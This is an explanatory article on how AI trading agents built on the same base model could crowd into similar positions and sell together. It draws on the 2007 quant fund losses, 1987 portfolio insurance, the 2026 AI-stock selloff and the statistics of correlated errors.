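# Crowding and correlated selling among AI trading agents built on the same base model

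## How trading agents come to share a model, and what crowding and unwinding mean

A trading agent is a program that uses a large language model to decide what to buy and sell, and can place the orders itself. A few companies make the leading models, so agents with different owners often run on the same one. Economists and financial regulators have asked whether such agents will end up with the same investments and then all try to sell at once. Investors with similar holdings have hurt one another this way before, even without using language models.

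In an invented example, five funds with different owners each use an agent built on the same model. A mid-sized company publishes its results, all five agents judge the stock cheap, and each fund buys $50 million of it. About $50 million of this stock changes hands on a normal day, so the five funds together hold about five days' worth of trading. Some weeks later, one fund loses money on something unrelated and needs cash by the evening. It sells its whole holding, and the price falls 3%. Nothing has happened to the company, but two of the other funds have a rule to sell any stock that drops by 3%, so they sell too. The price is now down about 5%, which triggers the last two funds' rules, and after they sell it is down close to 7%.

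Crowding means that many investors hold similar positions, and that those positions are large relative to what the market can absorb if everyone exits. It exists before anyone sells, and it can last for years without causing losses. Unwinding means closing out positions, and it is correlated when many holders do it at the same time. The five funds might have sold one by one at a profit if none of them had needed cash quickly.

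### Positions, borrowing and price impact

How far a sale moves the price depends on liquidity, the amount that investors can trade quickly without much effect on the price. The change that a purchase or sale does cause is its price impact. A common rule of thumb is

$$\text{price impact} \approx Y\,\sigma\,\sqrt{Q/V},$$

where Q is the amount sold, V is the amount that normally trades in a day, σ is the size of the stock's usual daily move and Y is a constant, often close to 1. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, uses a version of this square-root rule to simulate AI financial advisers. With Y at 1 and a usual daily move of 3%, the rule gives the numbers in the example: 3% after one fund has sold, 5.2% after three and 6.7% after all five. The last fund out gets the worst price, so every holder has a reason to go early. Slower selling does less damage, because new buyers arrive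 in the meantime.

The funds in the example hold only long positions, meaning that they own stock and gain when prices rise. A short position is a bet that a price will fall. The investor borrows shares, sells them, and has to buy them back later, making a profit if the price has fallen. Many quantitative funds are market-neutral, meaning that they hold long and short positions of equal size so that gains and losses from a move in the whole market cancel out. For example, a fund with $100 million of its clients' money might be long $300 million of stocks and short $300 million of others. If every stock falls 5%, the fund loses $15 million on its long positions and gains $15 million on its short positions.

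Our fund is still exposed to crowding. If another fund with the same positions closes them, it sells the stocks that both funds are long, which fall by, say, 2%, and buys back the stocks that both are short, which rise by 2%. Our fund loses $6 million on each side, or 12% of its capital, on a day when the market as a whole may hardly have moved. Something like this happened to quantitative funds in August 2007.

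Borrowing makes the problem worse. The fund's leverage, the ratio of its positions to its capital, was six. After the loss, its positions still total $600 million, but its capital has fallen to $88 million, so leverage has risen to 6.8. The broker that finances the fund may now make a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. To bring leverage back to six, the fund has to close $72 million of positions in the same stocks that were already moving against it.

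### What two agents can share

A trading agent is built on a base model, also called a foundation model. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, defines this as a large general-purpose system, trained on vast and diverse data, that others can adapt to specific tasks. The developer first trains the model to predict text. This stage, called pretraining, supplies most of the model's information about companies and markets. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on narrower data or on human preferences. Every customer gets the developer's fine-tuning, and a fund can add its own, for instance on financial documents or on the profits and losses of past trades.

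The fund builds the rest of the agent around the model. It writes instructions ("you manage a cautious portfolio of European shares"), connects price and news feeds, and supplies tools for calculating and placing orders. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of 185 studies, describes the usual design as a loop. The agent takes in market information, draws on a memory of earlier decisions, reasons about what to do and executes a trade, and the result feeds into the next round. Funds set risk limits in or around this loop, commonly with a risk overlay, an automatic rule that cuts exposure when volatility or losses pass a threshold.

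Two rival funds would normally keep their instructions and their agents' memories private. But if they rent their model from the same company, their agents share the base model and the developer's fine-tuning. Renting is the usual arrangement, with 63% of the financial firms in the Cambridge Centre's survey running internal workflows on outside foundation models. The funds may also buy the same news feed and use the same textbook formula for risk. So their agents can have a lot in common even if the two firms have never had any contact.

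The shared part can also change without either fund doing anything. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, point out that vendors update the models they host, so the version a firm tested may no longer be the one in use. If an update makes the model rate bank stocks as slightly riskier, all the agents that run on it may do the same in the same week. Some trading systems have several agents with separate roles, such as analyst, trader and risk manager, which debate before acting. If every role calls the same base model, the debate probably adds less variety than one would expect from the separate roles.

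### From a shared model to a falling price

A shared model can move prices only through four steps, each of which can fail.

1. Agents with the same base model form similar views. Different instructions and data can pull them apart, and a single agent is not fully consistent even with itself: Ren and colleagues note that these agents do not reliably repeat a decision on identical inputs.
2. Similar views lead to similar positions. They may not if one fund can buy only bonds, or if a human manager overrules the agent. Small positions in a very liquid stock also do not amount to crowding.
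3. Funds with similar positions have similar triggers for selling. A pension fund with no borrowed money can sit out a loss that forces a leveraged hedge fund to sell.
4. The selling pushes prices down far enough to cause more selling. Bargain hunters may step in first. And if the tightest limit in the five-fund example had been 4%, the first sale would have ended the matter.

Evidence for one step is easily mistaken for evidence for the whole chain. If two models read the same headline in the same way, that supports the step from shared model to similar views, but it doesn't show whether anyone will hold too much of the stock or have to sell it quickly.

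Agents can also act alike for reasons unrelated to the model. All five funds in the example read the same results, which may simply have been good, in which case five human analysts would have bought too. One could check by giving the same report to an agent built on an unrelated model. If that agent also buys, the shared information may be enough to explain the purchases.

Agents that can see each other's trades or messages may also trade alike because they copy each other, whatever models they run on. To measure copying, an experimenter needs an isolated baseline, which is the similarity among agents that cannot communicate. Only similarity above that baseline can count as copying.

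Funds can also sell together because of their risk rules, which matter most once prices are already falling. Volatility is computed from public prices, so funds that cut their holdings when it passes 20% will all cut at about the same time, even if they disagree about every stock. This can happen without a language model. In October 1987, by Kohli's account, investors had $60–90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, a set of formulas that sold as the market fell. Kohli estimates that up to $2 trillion is now under some form of volatility management.

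Researchers divide these sources of similarity differently. Kohli's simulation has three channels: shared data and risk models, a shared language model (usually called a monoculture), and synchronized automation. It has no channel for agents that copy one another. These distinctions matter for policy because requiring funds to use different language models would do little to reduce selling caused by a common volatility formula.

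### How concentrated the supply of models is

The ideal figure would be the share of all traded money that depends on each base model. Published figures measure other things and differ a lot.

The best source on which models financial firms use is the Cambridge Centre's survey. Of 342 firms, 76% use OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's, while 5% use no foundation model. Firms could name several providers, so these are not market shares. The percentages also cover every use of AI in a firm, and an insurer that answers customers' emails with a chatbot counts as much as a hedge fund. In the same report, economists at the Bank for International Settlements write that five providers account for over 80% of the foundation models that respondents use.

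The standard measure of provider concentration is the sum of the squared market shares. It is 1 if one company has the whole market and 0.2 if five companies have equal shares. Kohli calculates 0.66 for consumers, using a September 2026 figure from the web analytics firm Statcounter that gives one provider 80.5% of worldwide chatbot usage. But Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) shows that the firm counts referrals, which are visits to other websites that start from a link in a chatbot. This overstates the share of a chatbot that gives out more links than others.

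Visits to the chatbots themselves are less concentrated. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses estimates from Similarweb, another analytics firm, for the seven largest chatbots in October 2026. ChatGPT had 56.6% of visits, Google's Gemini 24.7% and Anthropic's Claude 11.7%. The sum of squares is then about 0.40, which is still high. It is equivalent to a market with two and a half equal providers, while Kohli's figure corresponds to one and a half. The lead is also shrinking. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of visits to generative AI sites fell from roughly 76% to around 53% within a year.

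Businesses spread their money more evenly. Kohli cites a finding by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025) that three providers received 88% of what companies spent on models, which gives a concentration of about 0.28. Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, ranks Anthropic first. The venture firm a16z has invested in OpenAI, and its survey of 100 executives at large companies puts OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. A few companies dominate by either estimate. In a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, 78% of the companies run OpenAI's models in production and 44% run Anthropic's, so at least 22% run both. They may not use both for the same decisions, since a bank, for example, could write software with one and summarise company reports with the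 other.

### How far investors let models trade

Many professional investors use language models, but very few let them trade. *Hedge funds accelerate Gen AI adoption as investor scrutiny rises, AIMA finds* (Pai, 2025) reports that 95% of fund managers surveyed by a hedge fund trade body use generative AI somewhere in their work, including for drafting emails. The investment consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers in February 2026. *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (Mercer, 2026) reports that 55% have built AI of some kind into at least one investment process, but only 5% give it autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over recommendations or trades. *Most asset managers are using AI* (InvestmentNews, 2026) adds that managers use it mostly for research and for generating ideas and signals, and far less for building portfolios or executing trades.

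*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网财经, 2026) reports the results of a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which about 100 regulated firms completed. About 80% of the firms have deployed AI agents, but only 2% give them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expect to let agents execute trades within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades on its own.

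Private investors may be less careful. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions. These people, too, mostly place the orders themselves. Ren and colleagues mention public contests in which fully automatic agents trade real money, but these surveys give no evidence that such agents move much of the market yet.

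Having a human approve each trade only partly prevents crowding. If fifty portfolio managers ask the same model for ideas and accept most of them, they can crowd into the same stocks even though a person approved every order. Human approval should help more once prices are falling and somebody has time to ask whether selling makes sense.

Much automated trading involves no language model. An index fund that rebalances on a fixed date follows a written rule, and so does a program that splits a large order into small pieces. Even funds that advertise AI often don't mean language models. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarises a study by Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu, who counted a hedge fund as AI-driven if its strategy description mentioned AI techniques for making predictions and trading signals, a definition that covers machine learning in general.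 Such funds made up about 2.7% of the hedge funds in the sample in 2023 and managed about $12 billion in 2024.

Their returns also moved together less than those of other funds with the same type of strategy. The average correlation between two AI-driven funds was 0.021, against 0.124 for two funds without AI. So a common technique did not lead to common positions, at least on average and in a small part of the market. This result is weaker evidence about language models, because a fund that trains its own model on data it chooses shares no base model with its rivals, and an average over many years can hide a few bad days when everyone sold.

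## The August 2007 losses of quantitative funds

The week of 6 August 2007 is the standard example of a crowded trade going wrong. Some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in history lost between 5% and 30% of their value in the first days of August, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose about 1.5% over the week. These were quantitative funds, which pick stocks by formula, and most were market-neutral. Their portfolios had a lot in common even though the funds used no language models and kept their methods secret.

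### From late July to 10 August

The trouble started with American mortgages. Two credit funds run by the bank Bear Stearns collapsed in June, and in July the hedge fund Sowood lost more than half its value and sold its portfolio to a rival, Citadel. Portfolios of cheap-looking stocks had also been falling gradually since the start of July, though nobody had much reason to connect the losses at Bear Stearns and Sowood with funds that traded hundreds of ordinary shares. In the week of 23 July, trading on the New York Stock Exchange rose to a record 2.9 billion shares a day.

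On Monday 6 August the S&P 500 gained 2.4%. It rose again on Tuesday and Wednesday, but quantitative funds lost heavily on those two days, while other kinds of hedge fund reported no major losses. On Thursday the wider market fell too, by almost 3%, amid growing worry about mortgages and news that the French bank BNP Paribas had suspended withdrawals from three funds. Quantitative funds lost money for a third day. On Friday the stocks that had caused their losses reversed and made up much of the loss.

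Newspapers reported losses at several funds. Renaissance Technologies told investors that a key fund was down 8.7% for the month so far. A Highbridge fund had lost 18% by the Wednesday, Tykhe Capital's largest fund about 20%, and a Goldman Sachs fund more than 30% in the week. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Even one such move would be practically impossible if returns followed a bell curve, so the funds' risk models must have underestimated how large losses could get.

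### A detector made from public prices

Hedge funds do not publish their holdings or their borrowing, so Khandani and Lo (2007), two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated a fund for their paper *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* They applied a simple trading strategy from the academic literature to historical prices and looked at when it lost money. Lo also worked for AlphaSimplex, an investment firm that helped pay for the research, but the study uses no inside information about the funds that lost money.

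The strategy is called contrarian because it bets that yesterday's price moves will partly reverse. Each day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. The amount it holds of stock i on day t is

$$w_{i,t} = -\frac{1}{N}\left(R_{i,t-1} - R_{m,t-1}\right),$$

where N is the number of stocks, R<sub>i,t−1</sub> is the stock's return on the previous day and R<sub>m,t−1</sub> is the average return of all the stocks on that day. A negative amount is a short position. The long and short positions add up to the same sum, so the portfolio is roughly market-neutral, and the next day the strategy starts again with new weights.

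Suppose there are only three stocks, and yesterday one rose 3%, one stayed flat and one fell 3%. The strategy shorts $100 of the stock that rose and buys $100 of the one that fell. It makes $2 if each reverses by 1% today, and loses $2 if each moves another 1% in yesterday's direction.

Betting on price reversals makes money on most days, because part of any price move comes from someone trading in a hurry and fades once that trade is over. But a fund that needs three days to sell a large holding pushes the stock down each day, so a contrarian who buys after the first day loses money on the second and third. Heavy contrarian losses without any news therefore suggest that someone is closing a large portfolio.

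Khandani and Lo applied the strategy to nearly all American common stocks priced between $5 and $2,000, from January 1995 to August 2007. They ignored trading costs, so nobody could have earned the profits they calculated, which averaged 1.38% a day in 1995. But they only needed to compare the strategy's performance in August 2007 with its normal performance.

| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Contrarian strategy, no extra borrowing | Contrarian strategy, leverage of eight |
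|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

In 2006 the strategy's daily return had a standard deviation of 0.52%. Based on that volatility, the three-day loss of 6.85% was 7.6 standard deviations, and Friday's gain was 11.4. Over the whole week the strategy lost only 0.43%, which was not unusual.

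The losses also differed by company size. Khandani and Lo sorted the stocks into ten groups by market value. From Tuesday to Thursday, the strategy lost 9.33% in the fourth-smallest group but only about 3.5% among the largest companies, and it made money among the very smallest. Large quantitative funds tend to avoid both ends of the range, because the smallest stocks are too hard to trade in bulk and the largest offer little profit. The losses were therefore concentrated where these funds would be expected to hold most of their positions.

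### What leverage did

A fund could have survived a loss of 6.85% over three days. The right-hand column of the table shows the same trades at a leverage of eight, meaning $4 long and $4 short for each dollar of capital. A fund with this leverage had lost more than a quarter of its capital by Thursday evening.

If the fund kept all its positions, it got most of the money back on Friday and finished the week down 1.7%. If it closed half of them on Thursday evening, it caught only half of the rebound and, by the same arithmetic, finished the week down about 13.6%. Many managers cut their positions, out of caution or because they had hit limits set by the brokers who financed them. Cutting was sensible for each of them, but it caused further losses for the others.

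Khandani and Lo had no data on how much the funds borrowed, so they estimated leverage of eight by calculating how much the strategy needed in 2006 to earn as much as it had in 1998. Its average daily return had fallen from 0.57% to 0.15%, so a fund had to borrow far more to satisfy its investors. Khandani and Lo attributed much of the decline to competition. By the start of 2007, the two relevant groups of hedge funds in the database they used managed over $160 billion.

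Crowding may have contributed to the funds' leverage. As more funds chased the same small profits, each had to borrow more and take bigger positions to earn the same return as before, which made their combined positions larger relative to what the market could absorb. Funds had little reason to stop because, as Khandani and Lo point out, even if all managers agreed to borrow less, each would gain by breaking the agreement.

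The same strategy was almost unaffected by an earlier crisis. In August 1998, Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was heading for collapse. On 21 August, that fund lost $550 million, while the contrarian strategy gained 1.04%. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer firms ran both bond and stock strategies in 1998, and that the stock strategies had less money and less leverage. By 2007, a firm with losses on mortgages was more likely to have a large stock portfolio to sell.

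### Dating the selling to the minute

The contrarian strategy changes its holdings every day, but many quantitative funds keep theirs for weeks or months. In a second paper with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008), the two researchers simulated this slower kind of investing too. They used five factors, which are characteristics by which funds commonly rank stocks:

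- book-to-market, the company's accounting value compared with its stock-market value
- earnings-to-price
- cash flow compared with market value
- price momentum, the stock's return over the past year without the latest month
- earnings momentum, how fast earnings have grown compared with their usual ups and downs.

Each month they ranked the roughly 1,500 companies in a broad index by each factor, then bought the top tenth and shorted the bottom tenth in equal amounts.

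If funds with such portfolios were closing their positions, the stocks at both ends of the rankings should have traded unusually heavily, and they did. The five rankings explained less than 5% of the differences in turnover between stocks before July 2007, but more than 10% in early August. They also explained 13.9% of the differences in returns on 8 August, the highest value of the year. This evidence does not depend on the contrarian strategy, and it links the unusual trading to the characteristics that quantitative funds used.

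Khandani and Lo then used about 805 million individual trades from July to September 2007 to track the five portfolios at five-minute intervals. At about 10:45 a.m. on 1 August, the book-to-market and earnings-to-price portfolios suddenly fell while the other three gained a little, and the episode ended by 11:30 a.m. They interpreted this as a brief unwinding by one or more funds that had bet on the first two factors and against the other three.

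A longer wave started when the market opened on Monday 6 August and lasted until about 13:00. It was strongest among financial companies. For example, shares of Radian, a mortgage insurer, opened at $23.27, fell as low as $17.44 and closed at $23.23, so the closing price alone did not show the drop. The contrarian strategy, run every five minutes, lost money on Radian in 35 of the day's 76 intervals, compared with about eight expected by chance. Bad news about mortgages could also have moved the stock, so Radian alone is weak evidence, but many of the stocks with the most such losses had similar rankings on the five factors.

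The five-minute strategy also roughly mimics a market maker, a trader who buys when others are in a hurry to sell and sells when they are in a hurry to buy. Every five minutes it buys the tenth of stocks that have just fallen most and shorts the tenth that have just risen most. On 3 August it made an average of 0.04% per five-minute period. It lost about 0.01% on 6 and 7 August and 0.19% on 8 August, and did not make money again until 14 August.

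Khandani and Lo conclude that market makers pulled back starting on 8 August. By 2007 hedge funds did much of the market making, and unlike the exchanges' official dealers, they could stop at any time. Turnover in the factor stocks was about as heavy on 6 and 7 August as on 8 and 9 August, except among stocks with extreme price momentum. Yet losses on the later two days were far larger and reached every group of stocks. If selling had not grown much, a shortage of buyers could explain the larger losses.

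The evidence that market makers withdrew is weaker than the rest of the account. Khandani and Lo did not observe anyone's capital, and a strategy that imitates market making also loses more when selling gets heavier or more urgent, even if every market maker stays. Their direct estimate of price impact does not settle the question, because it was already high in late July and jumped again only on 10 August, when prices were recovering. The estimate rose by half between 2 and 26 July, a large increase for three and a half weeks. They illustrate this rise by saying that a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved prices as much as a $353,000 trade on 2 July, a ratio that looks so extreme because their formula uses the logarithm of trade size.

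Investors who kept buying earned large returns. A contrarian portfolio based on the price moves of 8 August and held for five days returned 8.2% without extra borrowing.

### The unwind hypothesis and its rivals

Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis is that one or more large market-neutral portfolios were closed quickly, which moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Those funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further, and by Thursday the selling had spread to funds that mainly owned stocks. When the selling stopped, prices reversed most of their earlier moves.

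The rebound is the best evidence for this. If investors had learned something bad about the companies, prices should have stayed down. The calm in the wider market on Tuesday and Wednesday also fits, since a fund that closes equal long and short positions puts little pressure on the market as a whole.

It is still unclear who sold first, or why. Khandani and Lo think the most likely seller was a fund with several strategies, or a bank's own trading desk, that had lost money on mortgages and sold its stocks because they were the easiest thing to sell. The timing would make sense, because firms finish valuing their July positions in the first days of August. But Khandani and Lo acknowledge that several managers could have independently decided to take less risk, without realising how many others held the same positions. Prices would look much the same in both cases. The second explanation is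 more worrying as an example of crowding, because it doesn't require an emergency at any firm.

A rival explanation is that the factors had stopped working. Many stocks that are cheap compared with their accounting value belong to companies in financial trouble, and a credit crisis hurts such companies. This could account for much of the slow decline of value portfolios in July. It is a poor explanation for 8 to 10 August, when momentum portfolios also fell sharply and then everything recovered within days.

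The second study cites other analysts who reached similar conclusions at the time. Lehman Brothers, in research first released on 9 August 2007, blamed funds cutting their leverage, and Goldman Sachs Asset Management found similar losses in Japan, Britain and the rest of Europe. This is useful support, though Goldman ran one of the worst-hit funds and had an obvious interest in an explanation that cleared its models.

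Khandani and Lo argue that secretive competitors owned the same stocks because they had studied the same price history and found the same patterns in it, and because many of them bought their risk models from the same few suppliers. They add a thought experiment to show that funds can lose money this way just because their strategy is popular. Suppose a number of large funds bought every stock with an odd identification number and shorted every stock with an even one. The strategy would make no economic sense, but if one of the funds had to get out quickly, all the others would lose money.

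In 2007 the two researchers wrote that some industry professionals already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even the people directly involved "may not have been fully aware of the broader milieu" in which they were trading.

### October 1987: a shared rule

Investors can also sell together even when they don't own the same stocks for the same reasons. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. Part of the selling came from investors using formulas known as portfolio insurance.

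In a simplified example, a fund has $100 million and must never fall below $90 million. It keeps five times the difference between its value and $90 million in shares, so it starts with $50 million in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall 10%, the fund loses $5 million and the difference shrinks to $5 million, so it can now hold only $25 million in shares. It must therefore sell $20 million of its remaining $45 million in shares while the market is falling.

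Users of such a rule do not have to agree about any company, but the funds in 2007 held similar positions because they had made similar judgements about stocks. Rules began to affect their trading later, when losses passed the limits that managers and brokers had set.

In both cases, other investors could not tell why the sellers were selling. Khandani and Lo cite a theoretical paper by Gennotte and Leland (1990), which found that portfolio insurance can make crashes more likely. Investors cannot distinguish a mechanical sale from a sale by someone who knows something about the company, so they may take the fall in price as bad news and refuse to buy. A seller can help by announcing a large sale in advance, so that buyers know it has nothing to do with the companies. But a fund under pressure to sell has good reason to keep quiet, since rivals could sell ahead of it.

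Rule-based selling is still common. Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* describes sharp price swings in November 2026 that triggered further selling by systematic strategies.

### October 2026: a shared theme

A recent crowded trade was in the shares of companies that benefit from AI. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) gives figures from the Goldman Sachs unit that lends to hedge funds. Hedge funds were net sellers of a basket of about 100 AI-related stocks on every trading day from 8 to 14 October. They were mostly selling shares they owned rather than opening new short positions. Funds that pick stocks by human judgement lost money every day of the week to 15 October.

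On 15 October these funds fell by more than 0.8%, as did systematic funds and multi-strategy funds. According to Goldman, this did not happen on any day between the start of the Covid pandemic and the end of 2025, but it happened three times in 2026. So funds that advertised different methods were more exposed to the same stocks than their investors may have thought.

As in 2007, market-neutral funds did worse than the market. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* reports that an index of such funds lost 2.48% in October, its worst October on record, while the S&P 500 lost 0.87%. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade* reports that funds then reduced their risk in the first week of November, when the Nasdaq 100 had its sharpest one-day fall since March 2020.

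Unlike in August 2007, there was no Friday rebound. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff* puts the loss in the week to 20 November at more than 3%. Investors also had real reasons to sell, including doubts about AI companies and worries about regulation, so it is much harder than in 2007 to say how much of the fall came from crowding. The losses were uneven. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* lists Balyasny at −3.4% for October and an AI-focused fund at −33%, but Citadel's main fund gained 1.7% and Quantedge 7.2%. Enthusiasm for AI companies is enough to explain why so many funds held the same shares, whatever software they used.

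### Which of these conditions a shared base model would bring back

Quantitative funds were vulnerable in August 2007 because their positions overlapped, they had borrowed heavily, and none knew how much the others held. The losses also depended on somebody starting to sell and on buyers being scarce once that happened.

Overlap between portfolios is the condition that a common base model seems most likely to reproduce. In 2007 it came from shared data, research and risk models, and a base model contains much of the same published research about which stocks do well. If many funds ask it for a portfolio, they may get variations on the same few factors, unless their instructions and data make the answers differ. The events of August 2007 cannot show whether this would happen, since the funds had no such common model, but they do show that rivals can end up with similar portfolios without one.

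Funds using AI agents would know about as little about each other's positions as quantitative funds did in 2007. A fund may know that its competitors use the same developer's model, but it cannot see what they asked the model or what they bought. It could easily mistake a popular idea for its own discovery, as some managers seem to have done before 2007.

The effect of a shared model on liquidity is harder to guess. Prices recovered on 10 August partly, it seems, because new buyers went against the falling market and decided that the fall had nothing to do with the companies. If such buyers relied on the same model as the sellers, and it classified the fall as bad news about the companies, fewer of them might buy. This is speculation, and the model could just as well lead everyone to conclude that the stocks had become cheap.

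Sharing a base model does not by itself make funds borrow or force them to sell. A fund's managers decide how much to borrow and its brokers decide how much to lend, whatever software picks the stocks. A shared model may still increase borrowing indirectly if many agents find the same opportunity, profits shrink, and the funds borrow more to compensate, as funds probably did before 2007. The first large sale can also follow a loss on unrelated investments, as it may have in 2007. A model update could set off selling too, but a fund responding to an update can usually sell more gradually than one that must meet a margin call.

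## Why similar agents do not diversify, and how selling feeds on itself

In August 2007, many separately run funds lost money together, as if they were only a few funds. The same arithmetic applies to funds, human analysts and trading agents. When a thousand decision-makers make unrelated errors, most of the errors cancel, so the group is much more reliable than any one member. Adding more decision-makers soon stops helping if their errors are correlated.

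### The error that remains however many agents there are

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) splits each agent's trading into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its worth. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, buying it because of the $20 gap pushes the price toward $120. The non-corrective part is everything else, such as following a recent trend or reacting to the tone of a news story. For brevity, we call this part the agent's error, though it can be well reasoned.

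Suppose there are N agents, each agent's error has variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The covariance of each pair is then ρσ². The variance of the sum of all errors consists of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, and dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar r)=\frac{N\sigma^2+N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2}=\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\sigma^2.$$

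As N grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² stays the same. Suppose each agent's valuation of a share is typically off by $10. If the agents' errors are uncorrelated, the average of 100 valuations is typically off by $1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by $7.11, and even with a million agents it is off by $7.07.

The agents' effect on the market depends on the total of their orders rather than the average. If each of 100 agents typically buys or sells 1,000 shares by mistake, their combined net order is about 10,000 shares when the mistakes are unrelated and about 71,000 when the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5.

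The effective number of independent agents expresses the same result as a head count. It is the number of unrelated agents whose average would be exactly as noisy. The average of n unrelated agents has variance σ²/n, and setting this equal to the variance above gives

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

For 10 agents and ρ = 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or 1.82.

| Number of agents | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
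|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 1.998 |
| Upper limit (1/ρ) | 100 | 10 | 2 |

Even a tiny correlation between agents matters in a large population. With ρ = 0.01, a million agents provide no more diversification than 100 unrelated ones, yet someone comparing just two of them would need roughly 40,000 decisions to distinguish that correlation from zero.

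The formula assumes that all agents trade equal amounts and that ρ stays the same, and neither is likely in a real market. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, considers agents that respond to one another. If agents defer more to their peers under stress, their behaviour gains a common component even when no outside shock hits them all. A correlation estimated from calm months may then be too low for a day of market stress. The paper also proves a version of the floor for extreme losses, in which a shared foundation model puts a lower limit on the average loss in the worst cases, however many agents there are. Its numerical parameters are only illustrative, so the result does not show how high that limit is.

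### What mixing model families removes

Using models from several developers seems the obvious remedy. To see how much it could help, Ross and colleagues divide each agent's error into three unrelated components:

- a family component, shared by all agents whose models come from the same family, with variance σ<sub>a</sub>²
- a common component, shared by every agent whatever its model, with variance σ<sub>p</sub>²
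- an individual component, with variance σ<sub>ξ</sub>².

The total variance σ² is the sum of the three component variances. Two agents from the same family share the family and common components, so the correlation between their errors is (σ<sub>a</sub>² + σ<sub>p</sub>²)/σ². The correlation is σ<sub>p</sub>²/σ² for agents from different families, which share only the common component. Mixing families therefore removes σ<sub>a</sub>² from the covariance between the errors of agents from different families, but does not reduce σ<sub>p</sub>².

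For the whole population, let s<sub>f</sub> be the share of agents that use family f. The variance of the average error is then

$$\sigma_a^2\sum_f s_f^2+\sigma_p^2+\frac{\sigma_\xi^2}{N}.$$

If each provider has one family, the sum of squared shares is the provider concentration. In an invented example, the common component has a variance of 30, the family component 30 and the individual component 40. With a very large number of agents from one family, the variance of the average is 60. Two equal families lower it to 45 and ten lower it to 33, but it can't fall below 30 however many families there are. The effective number of agents rises from 1.7 with one family to 3.0 with ten, and its limit is 3.3.

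The benefit of using models from different developers therefore depends on the size of the common component. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, this component came mainly from giving all agents the same starting portfolio, so they ran out of cash or shares at similar times. A news feed that all agents read adds to it. Anything that models from rival developers share, such as overlapping training data, also belongs to the common component, because the family components are unrelated by definition. In a small panel of models, Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of sharing a provider, which suggests that the family component may be the smaller one.

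### Kohli's bound of about two

Kohli uses the same structure to estimate an effective number for AI financial advice. Each agent's view of the market has a personal part, which reflects the client's circumstances and makes up a share h of the variance. The rest comes from the model. Of this model-level variance, a share ρ<sub>x</sub> is common to all providers, and the remainder is specific to one provider. With provider concentration H, the average correlation between two agents' views is

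$$\bar\rho=(1-h)\left[\rho_x+(1-\rho_x)H\right],$$

because two randomly chosen agents have the same provider with probability H. As the number of agents grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ̄.

Kohli sets H at 0.66, ρ<sub>x</sub> at 0.48 and h at 0.4. The bracket is then 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66 = 0.823, and multiplying by 0.6 gives an average correlation of 0.494. The inverse of that is 2.02, so millions of clients would hold views about as diverse as those of two unrelated investors. If countless providers had tiny equal shares, H would be close to zero and the equivalent number of unrelated investors would rise only to 3.5.

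The 0.66 comes from the Statcounter figures, which probably overstate concentration, but replacing it with 0.40, the value based on visits to chatbots, raises the result only to 2.4. The result depends more on the personal share, which Kohli sets at 0.4 without giving a source. Kohli tries values from 0.2 to 0.9 in some simulations. The effective number is 1.5 at a share of 0.2 and 12 at 0.9. The bound is therefore a good argument that the number of clients hardly matters, but the figure of "about two" rests on a guess about how much personal circumstances change an agent's advice.

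### Loss spirals and margin spirals

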